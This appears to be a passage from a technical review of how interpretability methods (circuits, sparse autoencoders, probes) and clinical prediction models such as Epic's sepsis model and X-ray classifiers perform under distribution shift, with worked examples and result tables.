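The bracket and code models were tiny by current standards. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, tested explanations of three general language models, the largest with eight billion weights. Their explanations were circuits, small sets of connections that should reproduce the model's behaviour on a task when everything else is ablated. They scored a circuit C by

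fidelity = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(G) − m(∅)),

where m measures how strongly the network prefers the right answer to a wrong one, G is the whole model, and ∅ is the model with every connection ablated. A score of 1 means that the circuit matches the whole model, and 0 means that it does no better than the fully ablated one.

The researchers wrote several versions of each of four tasks, found a circuit for each version, and tested each circuit on the other versions. In one task, a prompt lists which object is in which box and then asks about one box. For Qwen2.5-7B, the circuit for questions about the first object had a fidelity of 0.93 on those questions but 0.27 on questions about the eighth object.

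In 43 of 136 pairs of versions, each version's circuit worked on the other version. Only one of the two circuits did in 86 pairs, and neither did in 7. In total, 172 of 272 attempted transfers succeeded (63%). Results varied by task, and circuits for completing a repeated sequence transferred in every case.

People built the explanation without using these versions, but the model may have been trained on similar text. An explanation can therefore lose fidelity on inputs from the model's training distribution because people built it from a narrower set.

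Building a circuit from a broader set of examples can help. In Llama-3.1-8B, a circuit for addition had a fidelity of 0.92 on addition and −0.17 on the box task, while the box circuit scored 0.60 on its own task and 0.12 on addition. A circuit of the same size built from an equal mixture of both tasks scored 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on boxes. The model was unchanged, so the improvement cannot be due to a change in how many features it used. But Rai and colleagues found that the combined circuit consisted mostly of connections from the two separate ones, so its high fidelity on both tasks does not show that the model used a single mechanism for them.

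Other recent work predicts whether a model will remain accurate, without explaining how it reaches each answer. In *Diagnosing Generalization Failures from Representational Geometry Markers*, Chou, Kirsanov and colleagues (2026) studied image classifiers, including 20 network designs trained on ImageNet, each available in an older and a newer version. They measured how many dimensions the activations for each familiar class effectively occupied. The newer versions were more accurate on ImageNet, but when the older version scored higher on both this dimension and a related measure, its activations worked better for recognising new kinds of object. This gives some support to the idea that narrow features make a model less useful under new conditions, but it does not bear on whether explanations of the model lose fidelity.

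For reasoning models, this kind of prediction is still difficult. *AIMO Interpretability Challenge* (Štefánik, Mondorf and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition in which entrants use a model's internals to predict whether it will still solve an olympiad problem after changes such as new numbers. In trials with a model of eight billion weights, a probe was right 58% of the time (plus or minus about 8 percentage points), and a method based on the model's internal confidence was right 69% of the time (plus or minus about 10). Guessing would be right half the time, so the probe may have been no better than chance.

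## Do features found inside language models still describe them on unfamiliar text?

A circuit explains how a model does one task. Researchers use sparse autoencoders more broadly, to find the features that a language model uses on any text. If this succeeded, the same list of features could describe the model's activations on both familiar and unfamiliar passages.

### How sparse autoencoders and probes work

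At each layer, a language model represents every token as a vector of activations, h. In GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI model, h has 768 numbers. Many researchers think h is roughly a sum of directions, one for each feature present in the text. A model can store far more features than h has numbers, as long as only a few are present at once. Researchers call this superposition.

An SAE tries to undo the sum in two steps:

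z = ReLU(W_enc h + b_enc)

ĥ = W_dec z + b_dec

The encoder computes a long list of numbers, z, known as latents, and ReLU sets the negative ones to zero. The decoder multiplies each latent by its own direction, which is a column of W_dec, and adds up the results to get ĥ, a reconstruction of h. These columns are the dictionary. Researchers collect activations from a large body of text and adjust the weights to minimise the average of

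‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σ zᵢ.

The first term penalises poor reconstruction, and the second pushes most latents to zero. Top-K SAEs instead keep only the K largest latents. To interpret a latent, people (or another language model) look at the passages on which it is most active and write a description, such as "mentions of living rooms".

A probe is trained on examples labelled for a chosen property. It fits one direction w so that σ(w·h + b) is close to 1 when the property is present and close to 0 when it is absent, where σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. An SAE needs no labels and can find directions nobody thought to look for.

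Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) and probes both depend on the text used to fit them. An SAE minimises average error over its training text, so omitting a direction that rarely occurs there adds almost nothing to that average. A probe uses whatever separates its labelled examples, including properties that only happen to occur alongside the one of interest. The descriptions of an SAE's features also depend on which passages someone inspected.

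### Probes on shifted text

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, compared ordinary probes with probes that receive a small selection of SAE latents instead of h. They used Google's nine-billion-weight model Gemma-2-9B and an SAE with about 131,000 latents. They trained both kinds of probe on ordinary examples, then tested them on 300 shifted examples for each of eight tasks. Three tasks changed the language, three altered the names of historical figures or replaced them with cartoon characters, and two used harder versions of standard tests of grammar and logic.

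The ordinary probes usually did better than the SAE probes on the shifted examples. But they also did better on familiar text, where SAE probes did better on only about 2% of datasets in one comparison. This result therefore does not show that the shift harmed the SAE probes more.

A latent that a language model had described as "mentions of living rooms" provides clearer evidence. It identified sentences containing the phrase "living room" with an AUROC of 0.99 in English but only 0.64 in French. When the researchers translated the phrase into 15 languages, the latent was most active on the English version and did not respond to the French one. The description makes the same error as saying that a model detects birds when it relies on the background. Mentions of living rooms and the words "living room" occur together in English text, so English passages could not show which of the two activated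 the latent.

Kantamneni and colleagues also checked whether the SAE probes had relied on irrelevant latents. For three tasks, they asked a language model to rank eight latents by relevance and kept only the best ones. Keeping one latent instead of eight raised AUROC on shifted text by 0.024 in one task and 0.052 in another, but they concluded that the third task needed all eight. These gains are small compared with the drop from familiar to shifted text. They are also uncertain, because an AUROC of 0.8 has a standard error of about 0.026 if half of the 300 examples are positive.

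### Google DeepMind's negative results

In a 2025 post, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues from Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported a similar test on detecting harmful intent in users' prompts. They trained probes on 4,046 prompts and tested them on 3,850 from other sources. The test prompts included unfamiliar attempts to get around the model's refusals and harmless requests that looked harmful.

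The team had expected a probe on a few SAE latents to generalise better, because it would have less room to pick up accidental patterns. The results were the opposite:

- Ordinary probes were nearly perfect, even on the shifted prompts.
- A single latent could not fit even the training prompts.
- About 20 latents fitted the training prompts and worked on similar ones, but did distinctly worse on the shifted set.
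- Further training of the SAE on chat data closed only about half of the gap.

The team also trained ordinary probes on all dimensions of the SAE's reconstruction ĥ. These also did significantly worse on the shifted prompts than probes on the model's activations h. The SAE had therefore lost information about harmful intent, so using few latents was not the only problem.

The team decided to give SAE research a lower priority, partly for this reason. Other groups had also reported poor results when they used SAEs to probe models, remove knowledge from them and steer them. SAEs had known defects, such as missing features and latents that fail to activate when they should, and their few successes seemed to the team to involve narrow or contrived tasks. The team still considered SAEs useful for suggesting hypotheses, and had used them to find accidental formatting differences between the harmful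 and harmless prompts in its data. The post acknowledges that removing those differences may have helped the ordinary probes.

Sam Marks, another interpretability researcher, objected that even an SAE that decomposed activations perfectly might not produce better probes. He thought the experiment tested whether classifiers generalise better when they depend on a few understandable concepts, not whether an SAE describes a model well. A team member replied that such a large gap still implied the SAEs had failed to find the right concepts, either because the SAEs were poor or because the model has no single concept of harmful intent. Marks's objection is sound for the probes on a few latents, but it doesn't explain why probes on the full reconstruction did poorly.

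### The faithfulness gap

Lim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Geometry-Adaptive Explainer for Faithful Dictionary-Based Interpretability under Distribution Shift*, propose a geometric reason for such failures. They describe the activations on a body of text by the second-moment matrix M = E[hhᵀ], which gives the average squared size of h along any direction. The active subspace is the span of the r directions in which this is largest. They define a similar subspace for the dictionary, using the r directions that account for most of its columns. Let Π be the matrix that projects vectors onto a subspace. The faithfulness gap is then

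Δ = ‖Π_OOD − Π_dec‖,

where Π_OOD belongs to the active subspace on new text, Π_dec belongs to the dictionary, and the bars denote the square root of the sum of squared entries. For two lines in a plane, the gap is √2 times the sine of the angle between them. It is 0 if they coincide and 1.41 if they are perpendicular.

If the dictionary's subspace matches the active subspace on familiar text, the gap is at most (2/γ)‖M_OOD − M_ID‖, where M_ID comes from familiar text. Here γ is the average squared size along the last direction included in the familiar active subspace, minus the average squared size along the first direction left out.

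Suppose h has two uncorrelated coordinates whose average squares are 4 and 1 on familiar text but 1 and 4 on new text, and r is 1. The active subspace turns from the first axis to the second, so the gap is 1.41. The shift in M has size √(3² + 3²) = 4.24 and γ is 3, so the bound is 2.83. A dictionary that covers only the first axis would lose an average square of 4 on the new text, compared with 1 for a dictionary that covers only the second. Lim and colleagues prove that the extra loss always lies between two multiples of Δ².

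However, a large shift does not always cause a gap. If the average squares change from 4 and 1 to 40 and 10, M shifts by 37.1 but the active subspace stays the same.

"Active" here means large, not necessarily important for the output. In Friedman and colleagues' bracket models, the directions with little variance were the ones that mattered on new inputs. So even when the gap is small, the features could leave out something important.

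Lim and colleagues measured the gap with r = 64, where the maximum is 11.31. They tested SAEs and transcoders, which are similar but predict the output of one of the model's layers from its input. The values for GPT-2 were:

| | Training text | Later web text | Financial filings | Prompts that induce false answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transcoder | 5.89 | 6.17 | 9.79 | 9.97 |
| SAE | 9.76 | 9.75 | 10.98 | 10.95 |

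Two random subspaces of this size in GPT-2's 768 dimensions would be about 10.8 apart. The transcoder's gap grows as the theory predicts. The SAE's subspace was already badly aligned on its training text, so the assumption behind the bound barely holds for it.

### Repairing the dictionary

The proposed repair leaves the encoder alone, so the same latents respond to the same text with the same strengths. Only their directions change:

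1. Run the model on about 2,000 unlabelled samples of the new text and find the active subspace. Rotate the dictionary's main directions into it, choosing the rotation that changes the dictionary least.
2. Refit the directions by regression so that the latents reconstruct the new activations better, with penalties for leaving the active subspace or moving far from the rotated dictionary.

The repair took 0.5 seconds for GPT-2 and 2.9 seconds for Pythia-1.4B (1.4 billion weights), not counting the search for good settings.

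Lim and colleagues' main fidelity score is a form of comprehensiveness. They replace the layer's activations with the reconstruction and record the model's score for a target token. They then measure how far that score falls when they remove the 32 most important latents, and divide the fall by the size of the change when they remove every latent. If the token's score is 10 with all latents, 4 without the top 32 and 2 with none, the fidelity score is (10 − 4)/(10 − 2) = 0.75. Fidelity can exceed 1 when the remaining latents lower the token's score.

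This calculation never uses the original model's score, so it cannot show whether the reconstruction matches the model. A better measure is how much the model's prediction loss changes when the reconstruction replaces the real activations, which would ideally be zero.

| Explainer | New text | Comprehensiveness, before → after repair | Change in loss, before → after repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 transcoder | Financial filings | 1.025 → 1.618 | 0.0201 → 0.0009 |
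| GPT-2 transcoder | Prompts that induce false answers | 0.737 → 0.963 | 0.0473 → 0.0014 |
| Pythia-1.4B transcoder | Prompts that induce false answers | 1.021 → 1.693 | 0.0354 → 0.0276 |
| Llama-3.1-8B SAE | Prompts that induce false answers | 0.789 → 0.794 | 0.0652 → 0.0602 |

The repair improved both measures in all four cases, though only slightly for Llama, the largest model. The researchers chose the settings for each kind of text using the same two measures on held-out samples, which favours their method.

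If the shift reduced fidelity, the scores before repair should be worse on new text than on familiar text, but mostly they were not. According to an appendix, the unrepaired transcoders had a comprehensiveness of 1.011 for GPT-2 and 0.746 for Pythia on familiar text. They scored higher in five of six tests on new text, and lower only for GPT-2 on prompts that induce false answers. For Pythia's SAE, the change in loss was 0.0246 on familiar text and between 0.0170 and 0.0252 on new text.

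The repair also raised comprehensiveness on familiar text, from 1.011 to 1.109 for GPT-2 and from 0.746 to 0.820 for Pythia. Lim and colleagues attribute this to small differences between any sample and the full training text. A simpler possibility is that refitting the directions improves the score whether or not the text differs from the training text.

### Does the gap cause the failure?

Lim and colleagues tested the two steps separately in the one case where the GPT-2 transcoder's score had fallen. They used r = 32 there, so the largest possible gap was 8.

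| Version | Gap | Comprehensiveness | Change in loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| No repair | 7.63 | 0.74 | 0.0473 |
| Rotation only | 0 | 0.44 | – |
| Refit only | 5.88 | 0.85 | 0.0058 |
| Both | 1.59 | 0.96 | 0.0014 |

The rotation closed the gap completely, but comprehensiveness fell from 0.74 to 0.44. It should have risen if the gap had been lowering the score. Refitting alone left most of the gap but achieved half of the full repair's gain in comprehensiveness and about 90% of its improvement in loss.

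The gap could still be one cause despite this test, because rotating the directions while the encoder stays fixed may itself do damage. Rotation before refitting gave the best result. For GPT-2's SAEs, with 512 directions kept, rotation alone raised comprehensiveness on all three kinds of new text, for example from 0.667 to 0.809 on financial filings. The theorems show that a gap makes a dictionary's main directions cover the new activations less well, but not that this is why explanations fail, and the size of the gap predicts comprehensiveness poorly.

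### New combinations of familiar features

Text can also be unfamiliar because it combines familiar features in a new way. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with three features stored in two activations. Features 1 and 2 occur together in training, as do features 2 and 3, but features 1 and 3 never do. The task is to tell whether the strength of feature 1, which ranges from 0 to 1, is above 0.5.

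To keep the arithmetic simple, the three features have the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (−1, −1). The activations are then (z₁ − z₃, z₂ − z₃), where z₁, z₂ and z₃ are the features' strengths. A probe that outputs "yes" when the first activation is above 0.5 classifies every training example correctly.

| Features present, each at strength 0.8 | Activations | In training? | Probe's answer | Right answer |
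|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | (0.8, 0.8) | yes | yes | yes |
| 2 and 3 | (−0.8, 0) | yes | no | no |
| 1 and 3 | (0, −0.8) | no | no | yes |

In the new combination, feature 3 cancels feature 1 in the only activation the probe uses. If both strengths are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the probe detects only a quarter of the cases in which feature 1 is above 0.5.

An SAE's encoder can fail in the same way, even with a perfect dictionary. A latent equal to ReLU(first activation) gives the exact strength of feature 1 on all training examples but gives 0 in the last row. No single weighted sum followed by ReLU can give the right strength for all three pairs.

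Sparse coding can still recover the features from the activations. It searches separately for each input, looking for non-negative strengths that reproduce the activations while keeping their total small. For (0, −0.8), only feature 3 can make the second activation negative, so its strength must be at least 0.8. That also adds −0.8 to the first activation, which only feature 1 can cancel. The search therefore returns features 1 and 3, both at 0.8, although they had never occurred together before. The probe or the encoder can fail here without the model relying on few features, since all three features are present in its activations.

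This difference grows with the number of features. For a million features with 100 present at once, Barin-Pacela and colleagues calculate that a search needs about 920 activations to recover them, while a linear method needs about 20,000. A typical layer has about 4,096 activations, which is between the two figures, though both leave out constant factors.

In larger simulations, the researchers again withheld some combinations from training. When they gave the search the true directions, it classified about 97% of the new combinations correctly, whether there were 50 features or 10,000. The true directions in a real model aren't known in advance, so the researchers also tested a classical method that alternates between searching for strengths and improving the dictionary. With up to 500 features, this method classified about 92% correctly, against 83% for a linear probe. With many more features,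 it could no longer learn a good dictionary and was less accurate than the probe.

### Wrong dictionary or wrong encoder?

An SAE could fail on new text because its dictionary lacks the right directions, or because its encoder picks the wrong ones. Barin-Pacela and colleagues tried to separate these causes by keeping each SAE's dictionary but picking directions with a search instead of the encoder. They then measured the correlation between the recovered feature strengths and the true ones, where 1 is perfect. Most SAEs scored between about 0.15 and 0.4 with either their own encoder or the search. The classical method, which learns its own dictionary, scored between 0.75 and 0.95. They conclude that the dictionary is the main problem.

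Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) also tested sparse autoencoders (SAEs) on artificial data with known features. Three of four leading SAE designs recovered only 7–9% of those features while explaining about 71% of the variance, and the directions in most of the SAE dictionaries were far from the true ones. A dictionary can thus reconstruct activations fairly well from mostly wrong directions.

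Top-K SAEs with 100 features were an exception. They learned good directions and scored about 0.87 on new combinations, but lost this advantage with 5,000 features. An appendix to *Stop Probing, Start Coding* also reports that replacing the encoder consistently helped across different numbers of features, most of all on new combinations. The encoder therefore seems to contribute to the failure, even if the dictionary matters more.

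The evidence from real language models is consistent with a fault in either the encoder or the dictionary. The reconstructions that lost information about harmful intent had passed through both. Lim and colleagues improved their scores by changing only the dictionary, but new dictionary directions can compensate for an encoder's mistakes. Barin-Pacela and colleagues tested sparse coding on Gemma-2-2B. Classifiers that used it averaged 95.8% accuracy, compared with 95.6% for ordinary probes and 94.6% for a Top-K SAE. However, that test used familiar text, because no public benchmark withholds known combinations of concepts.

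A more decisive experiment would test the original dictionary and one learned from shifted text on the same shifted text, with the latents for each chosen either by the encoder or by a search. If the search restored the model's behaviour with the original dictionary, the encoder had caused the failure. If only the new dictionary restored it, the original lacked the right directions. All four versions would need to use the same number of active latents, because a large dictionary can reconstruct almost any activation if enough latents are active.

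The "living room" latent would be a good first test. If a search on French sentences assigned that latent a high strength, the model would be using the same direction in both languages and the encoder would be failing to detect it in French. If the search found a different direction, or none that made sense, the latent would have represented only the English phrase.

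## How do clinical models perform at new hospitals and over time?

Tests on transformers and sparse autoencoders mostly measure whether an explanation still matches the model, while medical researchers have more often measured whether the model's predictions are still accurate. Their standard method is external validation, or testing a clinical model on patients from an institution that supplied none of its training data.

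A model may do worse at a new hospital because it relied on a shortcut. But the new hospital may also have harder cases or define the disease differently, the alarm threshold may not suit its patients, or the original test may have been too easy. Telling these causes apart requires a further experiment.

### Recognising the hospital

In 2018, Zech and colleagues knew of no earlier study that had tested whether networks for reading X-rays work at other hospitals. They trained networks to detect pneumonia on images from NIH, from Mount Sinai or from both, and kept 3,807 images from Indiana University's hospitals for external testing. The AUROCs were:

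| Training data | NIH | Mount Sinai | NIH and Mount Sinai pooled | Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

Networks trained at NIH did significantly worse at Mount Sinai, and those trained at Mount Sinai did significantly worse at NIH. The network trained on both did significantly worse in Indiana than on the pooled test images. For networks trained at a single hospital, performance in Indiana did not differ significantly from performance at the training hospital.

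The network with the largest fall in AUROC, from 0.931 to 0.815, ranked patients in Indiana no worse than it did within either training hospital, where it scored 0.733 and 0.805. The 0.931 was measured on the two hospitals' pooled patients. It was high because AUROC compares patients who have pneumonia with patients who don't, and in about three-quarters of the pooled pairs, the patient with pneumonia came from Mount Sinai and the other from NIH. The reported figures imply that the network ordered nearly all of those pairs correctly, which it could have done just by recognising the hospital.

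Zech and colleagues trained a separate network to recognise which hospital an image came from, and it correctly identified 99.95% of the NIH test images and 99.98% of those from Mount Sinai. They also divided images into 49 regions. On average, 36 of these were each enough on their own to identify an NIH image with at least 95% certainty, so covering the technician's marker would not hide the hospital.

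A network also correctly identified whether each of 6,254 test images came from Mount Sinai's inpatient wards or its emergency department. The two departments used portable scanners from different manufacturers, and the emergency images were stored with black and white reversed. The researchers noticed this only when they looked through the images. Pneumonia was more common on the wards than in the emergency department (41.1% against 32.8%), so a model could use the scanner as a shortcut for predicting pneumonia even within one hospital.

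These results show that X-rays contain information about their source, but a pneumonia network might not use it. To test whether it does, Zech and colleagues built five training sets that differed only in the pneumonia rate at each hospital. Every set had 10,000 patients from each hospital and an overall pneumonia rate of 5%.

| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai | Rate at NIH | AUROC on pooled test images | AUROC in Indiana |
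|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

When the hospital did not predict pneumonia, the network did equally well on the pooled images and the Indiana images. As the hospital became more predictive, the pooled score rose and the Indiana score fell. The gap between the scores is good evidence of a shortcut because the researchers changed only the link between hospital and disease. The fall in Indiana is less certain because only 39 of the Indiana images showed pneumonia, and the 95% confidence intervals for the highest and lowest Indiana scores overlap (0.645 to 0.819 and 0.552 to 0.730).

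The network trained on both hospitals' natural data scored well above 0.5 within each hospital, so it did not rely only on identifying the hospital. Like the Waterbirds networks, it seems to have combined a shortcut with more useful features.

Patients and labels also differed between NIH and Mount Sinai, so networks trained at each learned somewhat different tasks, which complicates the transfers between them. Most of the Mount Sinai images came from inpatients too unwell to go to the radiology department. The labelling software there counted pneumonia as present when a radiologist mentioned it as a possibility.

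### Records of care as well as illness

External validation can also miss a shortcut. Doctors treat a collapsed lung by inserting a tube into the chest, and many of the NIH images labelled "collapsed lung" show the tube. Zech and colleagues warn that a network might learn to detect the tube. Such a network could do well at hospitals everywhere, since they all use chest tubes, but it would miss emergency department patients who had no tube yet.

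Electronic health records contain many similar traces of what doctors already suspect. The best-known case involves sepsis, a reaction to infection that damages the organs and needs prompt treatment. In 2018, Epic Systems, a large US supplier of electronic records, released a model that repeatedly scores each patient's risk of sepsis. The model was a logistic regression, which adds up weighted inputs and converts the total into a probability. According to Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, Epic developed and validated the model on 405,000 patient encounters. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted it.

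In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021), Wong, Otles and colleagues tested Epic's sepsis prediction model at the University of Michigan's hospital. Sepsis occurred in 7% of 38,455 hospital stays, and the model's AUROC was 0.63, much lower than Epic had reported.

In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers said Epic "isn't wrong in their analysis" but had defined sepsis by billing codes, which he considered imprecise and not clinically meaningful. Some of the gap between Epic's results and Michigan's may therefore come from different definitions of sepsis rather than the move to a new hospital.

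A later evaluation, *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026), lists this among the possible reasons for the first version's poor results. Another is that the model used antibiotics as a predictor. Suppose a doctor suspects sepsis at noon and orders antibiotics, the model's score rises at 12:15, and the patient meets the formal criteria for sepsis at 3 pm. The rise counts as a warning almost three hours early, even though the doctor already suspected sepsis.

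Antibiotics are associated with sepsis at every hospital, so they are not quite a shortcut. But they appear too late to be useful for predicting it, and an evaluation will show this only if it counts predictions made before staff acted on suspected sepsis.

The first version's results also varied widely between hospitals. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026) reports AUROCs between 0.47 and 0.83 in external evaluations. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* describes a comparison in which the model did worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several illnesses. Sepsis may be harder for any model to predict in those patients, whichever features it uses.

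### The second version of the sepsis model

Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022. According to *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (2026), it combines many decision trees, trains on each hospital's own records, and predicts sepsis as defined by Sepsis-3, an international clinical standard. Its inputs still include medications and procedures. By August 2025, 95 healthcare organisations with 731 hospitals were using it, while more than 100 still used the first version.

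Wong and colleagues followed the second version in live use at four US health systems, covering 227,091 hospital visits. All four had tuned it on data from their own past patients.

| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| AUROC, counting only scores before staff showed suspicion | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.89 | 0.90 |
| Score threshold that catches 60% of sepsis cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
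| Flagged patients who developed sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Sepsis cases that began in the emergency department | 39% | 44% | 72% | 60% |

These AUROCs are close to the 0.83 to 0.86 that Epic had found at three sites. The first version scored between 0.65 and 0.84 on the same patients, so easier cases do not explain the improvement. Epic introduced local training, a new definition of sepsis, a different kind of model and better inputs at the same time, so any of these could explain it.

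The second row addresses the problem with antibiotics. Wong and colleagues assumed that staff first suspected sepsis when they ordered antibiotics, a body-fluid culture or a lactate test, whichever came first. Counting only the scores from before that order lowered the AUROC by just 0.01 to 0.03, so the second version did more than repeat the doctors' suspicions. The first version did worse in the same comparison.

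A hospital cannot simply copy another's threshold. To catch 60% of cases, Michigan would have to flag scores of 14 and above, but Emory could flag only those of 37 and above. A copied threshold can therefore miss many cases even if the model ranks patients well, as happened with the X-ray classifier at Stanford.

Michigan and Oregon, where the AUROC was lowest, supplied data only from hospitals that treat complex cases. More of their sepsis cases began after admission, when sepsis is harder to predict, so the AUROC could differ between sites even if the model didn't rely on a shortcut.

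The results also depend on which predictions the researchers counted. The figures above are based on whether a patient's score ever crossed the threshold before sepsis began. When the model has to predict whether sepsis will begin within the next four hours, the AUROC falls to between 0.75 and 0.86, and staff would have to check 24 to 69 alerts to find one case. The evaluation also left out patients who met the sepsis criteria in their first hour without a completed blood count, because Epic considers the model's early scores unreliable. At Michigan, this removed 30% of all sepsis cases.

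In this study, the definition of sepsis depended partly on the care patients received. Patients counted as having a suspected infection only if staff took a culture and gave antibiotics, so untreated sepsis could not appear in the results. An alert could also prompt staff to order both, making the prediction more likely to count as correct. Wong and colleagues found no significant change in recorded sepsis rates after the hospitals switched models, which makes a large effect of this kind less likely. However, the hospitals had already been receiving alerts from the first version.

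### The same hospital in later years

A model can also encounter new conditions at the same hospital as treatments, patients and record-keeping change. Cabanillas Silva, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Longitudinal Model Shifts of Machine Learning–Based Clinical Risk Prediction Models*, examined this at a community hospital and a specialist heart and diabetes centre in Germany. Several of them worked for Dedalus, a healthcare software company. The team trained separate models for delirium, sepsis and acute kidney injury at each hospital, using records up to 2017 at the community hospital and from 2017 and 2018 at the heart centre. They tested the models on later records, up to 2021.

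Before training, clinicians removed inputs that might reveal the answer. Some usually appear only after the illness begins or a doctor suspects it, and others are tests that doctors order only for high-risk patients.

No model's AUROC changed significantly from year to year, even during the COVID-19 pandemic. At the community hospital, however, the sepsis model raised more and more alerts:

| Year | Patients with sepsis | Patients with an alert | AUROC |
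|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 1.67% | 11.86% | 0.963 |
| 2019 | 1.49% | 13.12% | 0.964 |
| 2020 | 1.24% | 14.65% | 0.955 |
| 2021 | 1.66% | 17.17% | 0.956 |

Sepsis was as common in 2021 as in 2018, but the model issued 45% more alerts. Even if it had caught every case, at most 14% of its alerts could have been correct in 2018 and 10% in 2021, a decline that the AUROC did not reflect.

The researchers suggest that the alerts increased because patient records were getting longer and contained more observations that could trigger an alert. The rise began before the pandemic. But records also grew at the heart centre, where the sepsis alert rate stayed at about 13%, so longer records cannot be the whole explanation.

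Cabanillas Silva and colleagues concluded that the changes had not made the models less useful. They based this on net benefit, the share of patients with a correct alert minus a penalty for false alarms. At a risk threshold of p, each false alarm subtracts p/(1 − p) times what a correct alert adds. The sepsis threshold at the community hospital was 2.67%, so one correct alert offset about 36 false ones. On that scale, five extra false alarms per 100 patients cancel less than a tenth of the benefit of catching every case. Nurses who answer the alarms might weigh false ones differently. The paper cites another hospital that shut down its sepsis model after alerts more than doubled during the pandemic.

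The predicted probabilities for sepsis and delirium also became less accurate in some years, but those for kidney injury did not. Kidney injury was labelled from laboratory values, and sepsis and delirium from discharge codes. The researchers suspect that coding habits changed. This would fit the Boston hospital records, where predictions worsened after a switch to new disease codes.

The records did not include when each illness began, so the researchers evaluated the models at the end of the hospital stay, with the whole record available. This is an important limit on the study as a test of early warning, because high and stable scores at the end of a stay do not guarantee equally stable predictions on the first day.

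### Leakage and changed disease rates

Data leakage occurs when information about the test cases gets into training, which makes the original test too easy. It can produce a large apparent drop in performance at a new hospital even if the model works equally well in both hospitals.

*Artificial intelligence framework for multi-pathology risk assessment from retinal fundus images* (Vasilev, Savchenko and colleagues, 2026) describes a network trained to detect 15 conditions from photographs of the back of the eye. On held-out images, its AUROC was between 0.95 and 0.99 for every condition (0.976 on average). In a clinical test on 68 cases, it got 64.7% right (95% confidence interval 52.9% to 76.5%). AUROC and accuracy are different measures, so the gap between the two figures is meaningless, but the clinical result is clearly poor. The paper proposes four explanations.

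The first is leakage. The researchers had divided their data by image, so photographs of one patient could appear in both the training and test sets. They had no complete list of which images came from the same patient, so they matched images by the pattern of blood vessels, which is distinctive for each eye. They then trained new versions, keeping each patient's images in one set. The average AUROC fell only from 0.976 to 0.934, but the average F1 score, which combines the share of cases found with the share of flagged cases that are correct, fell from 0.931 to 0.623. Much of this fall probably came from removing the leakage, though regrouping the images also changed the mix of conditions in the test set.

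The second explanation is a change in disease rates. Healthy eyes made up 21% of the original test images but 51% of the clinical cases, which the researchers estimate could account for 8 to 12 percentage points of the gap. However, the share of healthy eyes that the model classified correctly also fell, from 93% to 57%. A change in the number of healthy eyes would not by itself cause that drop, so something else must have changed.

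Small changes could be enough, because the network classifies an eye as healthy only if all 15 disease scores are below 0.5. If false alarms for different diseases are independent and equally common, the network correctly classifies 93% of healthy eyes when the false alarm rate is about 0.5% per disease, but only 57% or slightly less when it is about 4%. A network can therefore rank patients well for each disease and still misclassify nearly half of the healthy ones.

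Third, the paper suggests that the clinic may have used unfamiliar cameras. This fits poorly with its report that all 68 test cases came from an institution that had supplied training data and used the same devices.

The fourth explanation is shortcut learning. For example, cataracts blur photographs of the retina, so the network may detect cataracts by image quality. This is plausible, but the researchers did not test it by varying blur independently of disease, the way Zech and colleagues had varied the hospitals' pneumonia rates. So the poor clinical result is not evidence that the network relied on blur.

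### Poor thresholds and missed melanomas

Vaussenat, Bhattacharya and colleagues (2026), in *NeuroPlast*, report two external tests that help separate the causes a little further. In one, they trained a network on chest X-rays of children in Guangzhou, China, and applied it to images from Qatar and Bangladesh. Accuracy fell from 97.9% to 79.5%. The network still detected 99.4% of pneumonia cases but correctly identified only 59.4% of healthy patients.

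The AUROC remained high, at 0.949, which points to a poorly placed threshold. If the scores in both groups followed bell curves of equal width, the best threshold would give an accuracy of about 88%, recovering a little under half of the loss. The remaining loss may be smaller than it looks, because the 97.9% was probably too favourable. The researchers had adjusted the training schedule after seeing the standard one fail on this dataset, and a rule fixed in advance gave 92.5%.

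The second test used a network that sorts close-up photographs of skin into seven diagnoses. It was trained on a dataset from Vienna and tested on one from Barcelona. Its accuracy fell from 81.7% to 65.2%, and the share of melanomas it detected fell from 45.2% to 18.6%.

The network already missed over half of the melanomas in Vienna. This was not apparent from its overall accuracy because 67% of the Vienna images showed ordinary moles, and it classified 95.6% of those correctly. Labelling every image as an ordinary mole would have given 67% accuracy.

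Leakage accounts for only part of the fall in accuracy. Some lesions had several photographs, which could end up in both the training and test sets. Keeping each lesion's photographs in the same set lowered the Vienna accuracy from 81.7% to 79.5%, leaving a gap of about 14 points. The same correction lowered the accuracy of a stronger, pretrained network more, from 89.9% to 85.0%.

Changed disease rates alone cannot explain the missed melanomas, because the detection rate counts only melanomas. Different cameras, differences in the melanomas' appearance or stage, different labelling, or reliance on a shortcut could all lower it. It could also fall if the melanoma scores dropped but kept their order. Vaussenat and colleagues give no AUROC for Barcelona, so their results don't show whether the threshold was poor or the model lost its ability to rank patients.

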